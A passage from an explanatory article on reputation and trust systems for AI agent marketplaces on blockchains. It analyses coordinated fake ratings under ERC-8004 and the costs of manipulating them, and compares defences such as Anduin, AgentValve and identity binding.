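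The reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence of coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts made no further transactions. Independent customers would be unlikely to behave this way, so coordinated rating is a real problem even if the exact percentages are uncertain.

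Among Ethereum agents that kept some ratings after filtering, flagged ratings had raised the average score by a median of 11 points. The increase was 15.9 points for agents with a valid file and a declared service, which buyers would be most likely to consider. On BNB Smart Chain, by contrast, flagged ratings lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points. Most ratings from the group of 20 accounts there were exactly 70, so some may have come from scripts filling the registry rather than from attempts to harm competitors.

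### What it costs to change a score

The registry's summary function takes a simple average of ratings and accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Restricting ratings to the range 0 to 100 would prevent that, but the median agent would still need only one more perfect score to pass 90. In the study, manipulation therefore costs the same as one rating, from $0.0027 on Base to $0.055 on Ethereum.

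The median rating, unlike the average, would not let one extreme rating dominate, but an attacker could still outnumber the genuine reviewers. At Base's prices, posting as many fake ratings as the 1,552 already there would cost about $4.

A rating costs little even compared with the small sums agents earn. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. The study did not measure whether anyone lost money by relying on a manipulated score.

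ERC-8004 warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks and requires anyone who requests a summary to specify which reviewers to count. But it does not provide a way to identify trustworthy reviewers.

Filtering ratings by proof of payment would leave very few, because at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a completed task. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings with a claimed proof, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Checking the proofs would expose invented payments, but not real payments between two accounts with the same owner.

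### Ratings that follow the money

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use payments without counting those an attacker makes to itself. The system ignores written ratings and looks for sellers that a buyer has never used but that other customers of the buyer's existing sellers have paid.

Suppose buyer X has paid $4 to a data seller, P. Another buyer has paid $8 to P and $8 to a new seller, N, and a third buyer has paid $1 to each. The simplest version of Anduin treats each payment as a pipe whose width is the amount paid. N's rating is the most that could flow from X to N through P and the other buyers. X's $4 payment limits the flow, so the rating is 4. A second version counts the flow through each of the other buyers separately, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. A third version multiplies X's $4 payment by the number of buyers that P and N have in common, which gives 4 ×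 2 = 8.

An attacker that owns seller N can have fake buyers pay N any amount, because the attacker gets the money back. But to connect N to buyer X, the fake buyers must also pay a seller that X already uses, such as P, which the attacker does not own. N's rating from X's point of view cannot exceed the total that the fake buyers pay to such sellers. A thousand fake buyers that pay P one cent each therefore add no more than one that pays P $10.

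Ramji and colleagues tested the system on payments made through x402, the agent payment protocol described earlier. They ranked sellers for each of 813 buyers that later tried a new seller, and calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to put its own seller near the top of all 813 lists.

| Ranking method | Buyers whose next seller ranked first | Cost of reaching first place | Cost of reaching the top 25 |
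|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of buyers in common | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, simplest version | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, each buyer counted separately | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, wider pipes | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The third version predicted buyers' choices about as well as counting buyers in common, but capturing first place cost 23 times as much. That cost, $8,259, equals 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in total. However, an attacker targeting only the largest buyer could reach first place on that buyer's list for $291, or 2.3% of the buyer's spending. The third version's advantage also shrinks if buyers look further down the list.

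The guarantee assumes that the attacker owns none of the sellers X has already paid. Suppose X once bought something for $1 from a seller the attacker owns. A thousand fake buyers could each pay $1 to that seller and $1 to N, and the attacker would get all of it back. Under the second and third versions, N's rating would be 1,000. At the paper's average fee of $0.017 per payment, the fees would total about $34. The simplest version would limit N's rating to the $1 X had paid, but it ranks sellers poorly because it often gives several the same score.

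Payments are also an imperfect sign of quality. A buyer that received poor service has still paid for it, and 51.1% of buyer–seller pairs in the data had made only one payment. The test measured whether Anduin could predict which seller a buyer would choose, not whether the buyer was satisfied. The attack might also cost less than the table suggests, because the fake buyers receive real services from honest sellers, and the attacker may have a use for those services.

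### Limits on how much a cheat can take

Another approach is to accept that some sellers will cheat and limit the damage. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) counts more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchains by October 2026 and allows for an attacker that controls any number of them. Its protocol represents trust as links between agents, each with a monetary limit. If X trusts Y up to $10 and Y trusts N up to $5, X can pay N up to $5 through Y.

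When X pays N $5, the protocol reserves $5 on both links so that no other payment can use it. If X reports that it is satisfied, the protocol releases the reserved amount and creates a direct link from X to N worth another $5. If X complains, both links permanently lose $5. If X reports nothing, the protocol eventually releases the amount without creating a new link.

An attacker's identities can trust one another without limit, but an honest agent's payment can reach them only through a link that an honest agent has extended. With two such links of $10 each, honest agents can have at most $20 at risk at one time. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within this limit.

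An attacker can still pose as a buyer and use false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. It must first pay an honest seller and report that it is satisfied to get a link into the honest part of the network, and each complaint uses up some of that link. If paths can have at most four links, the attacker can destroy at most $3 of trust between honest agents for every dollar it pays them.

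A new seller can pay a non-refundable fee to receive a link of equal value from a TrustRoot, an agent that the protocol assumes to be honest. A seller that pays $5 can accept up to $5 from strangers, so if it takes their money and disappears, it only breaks even.

The protocol cannot stop a seller from doing $100 of good work for X to earn a $100 link, then exploiting that link later. *Tempting the Agent* models when a seller might do this. The limit also depends on honest buyers recognising and reporting bad work. Processing a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 at Ethereum's prices, or 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment of $0.01, so the protocol makes more sense for larger deals.

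### Tying names to people and firms

Neither system prevents a party from having many names. A market could prevent this by tying each agent to a person or firm that must answer for it. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that a one-time registration is not enough, because an operator can later replace the agent's code. Their scheme, BAID, verifiably links the responsible user, the agent's code and the agent's blockchain identity.

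Such a link could help others detect changes that don't alter an agent's name. ERC-8004 attaches ratings to an agent's number, which stays the same when the owner sells the agent's token. A cheat could therefore buy the token of an agent that already has good ratings.

Identity binding assumes that someone can verify who the responsible party is and that this party cannot easily obtain another identity. If a firm can cheaply set up a new subsidiary for each agent, binding only makes a new name more expensive. It deters cheating when the cost of the new name, the lost business and any legal penalty together exceed the gain. Even a verified firm may do poor work, so buyers would still need a record of its conduct.

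Verification is easier where somebody runs the market. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems under one organisation, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A marketplace operator can check its members and expel them. In an open environment, agents depend on public infrastructure, and the report lists identity standards for agents as one of the parts still missing.

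### Starting from one's own dealings

An attacker can invent almost any history between its own accounts, so Anduin and AgentValve give special weight to a buyer's own dealings. Anduin reaches new sellers only through sellers the buyer has already paid. AgentValve gives the buyer a direct trust link to a seller after a deal that satisfied the buyer. An agent using ERC-8004 could do something similar by counting only reviewers whose past ratings matched its own experience.

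These designs do not require an agent to have dealt with most of the market. In the Anduin test, buyers could rate an average of 381 sellers they had never paid. Piatek and colleagues' proposal for BitTorrent used intermediaries in a similar way.

Agents with no history still need a way to choose their first partners. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90 days of payments that Ramji and colleagues used, only 3,656 made another payment in the following 30 days. Anduin cannot rate any sellers for a new buyer, so Ramji and colleagues suggest that the buyer start with a list of approved sellers. AgentValve uses its TrustRoots for the same purpose. A new agent's first deals then depend on the judgement of whoever chose the sellers or the TrustRoots. An agent that trusts neither can make a few small purchases from strangers and keep its own record of what they deliver.
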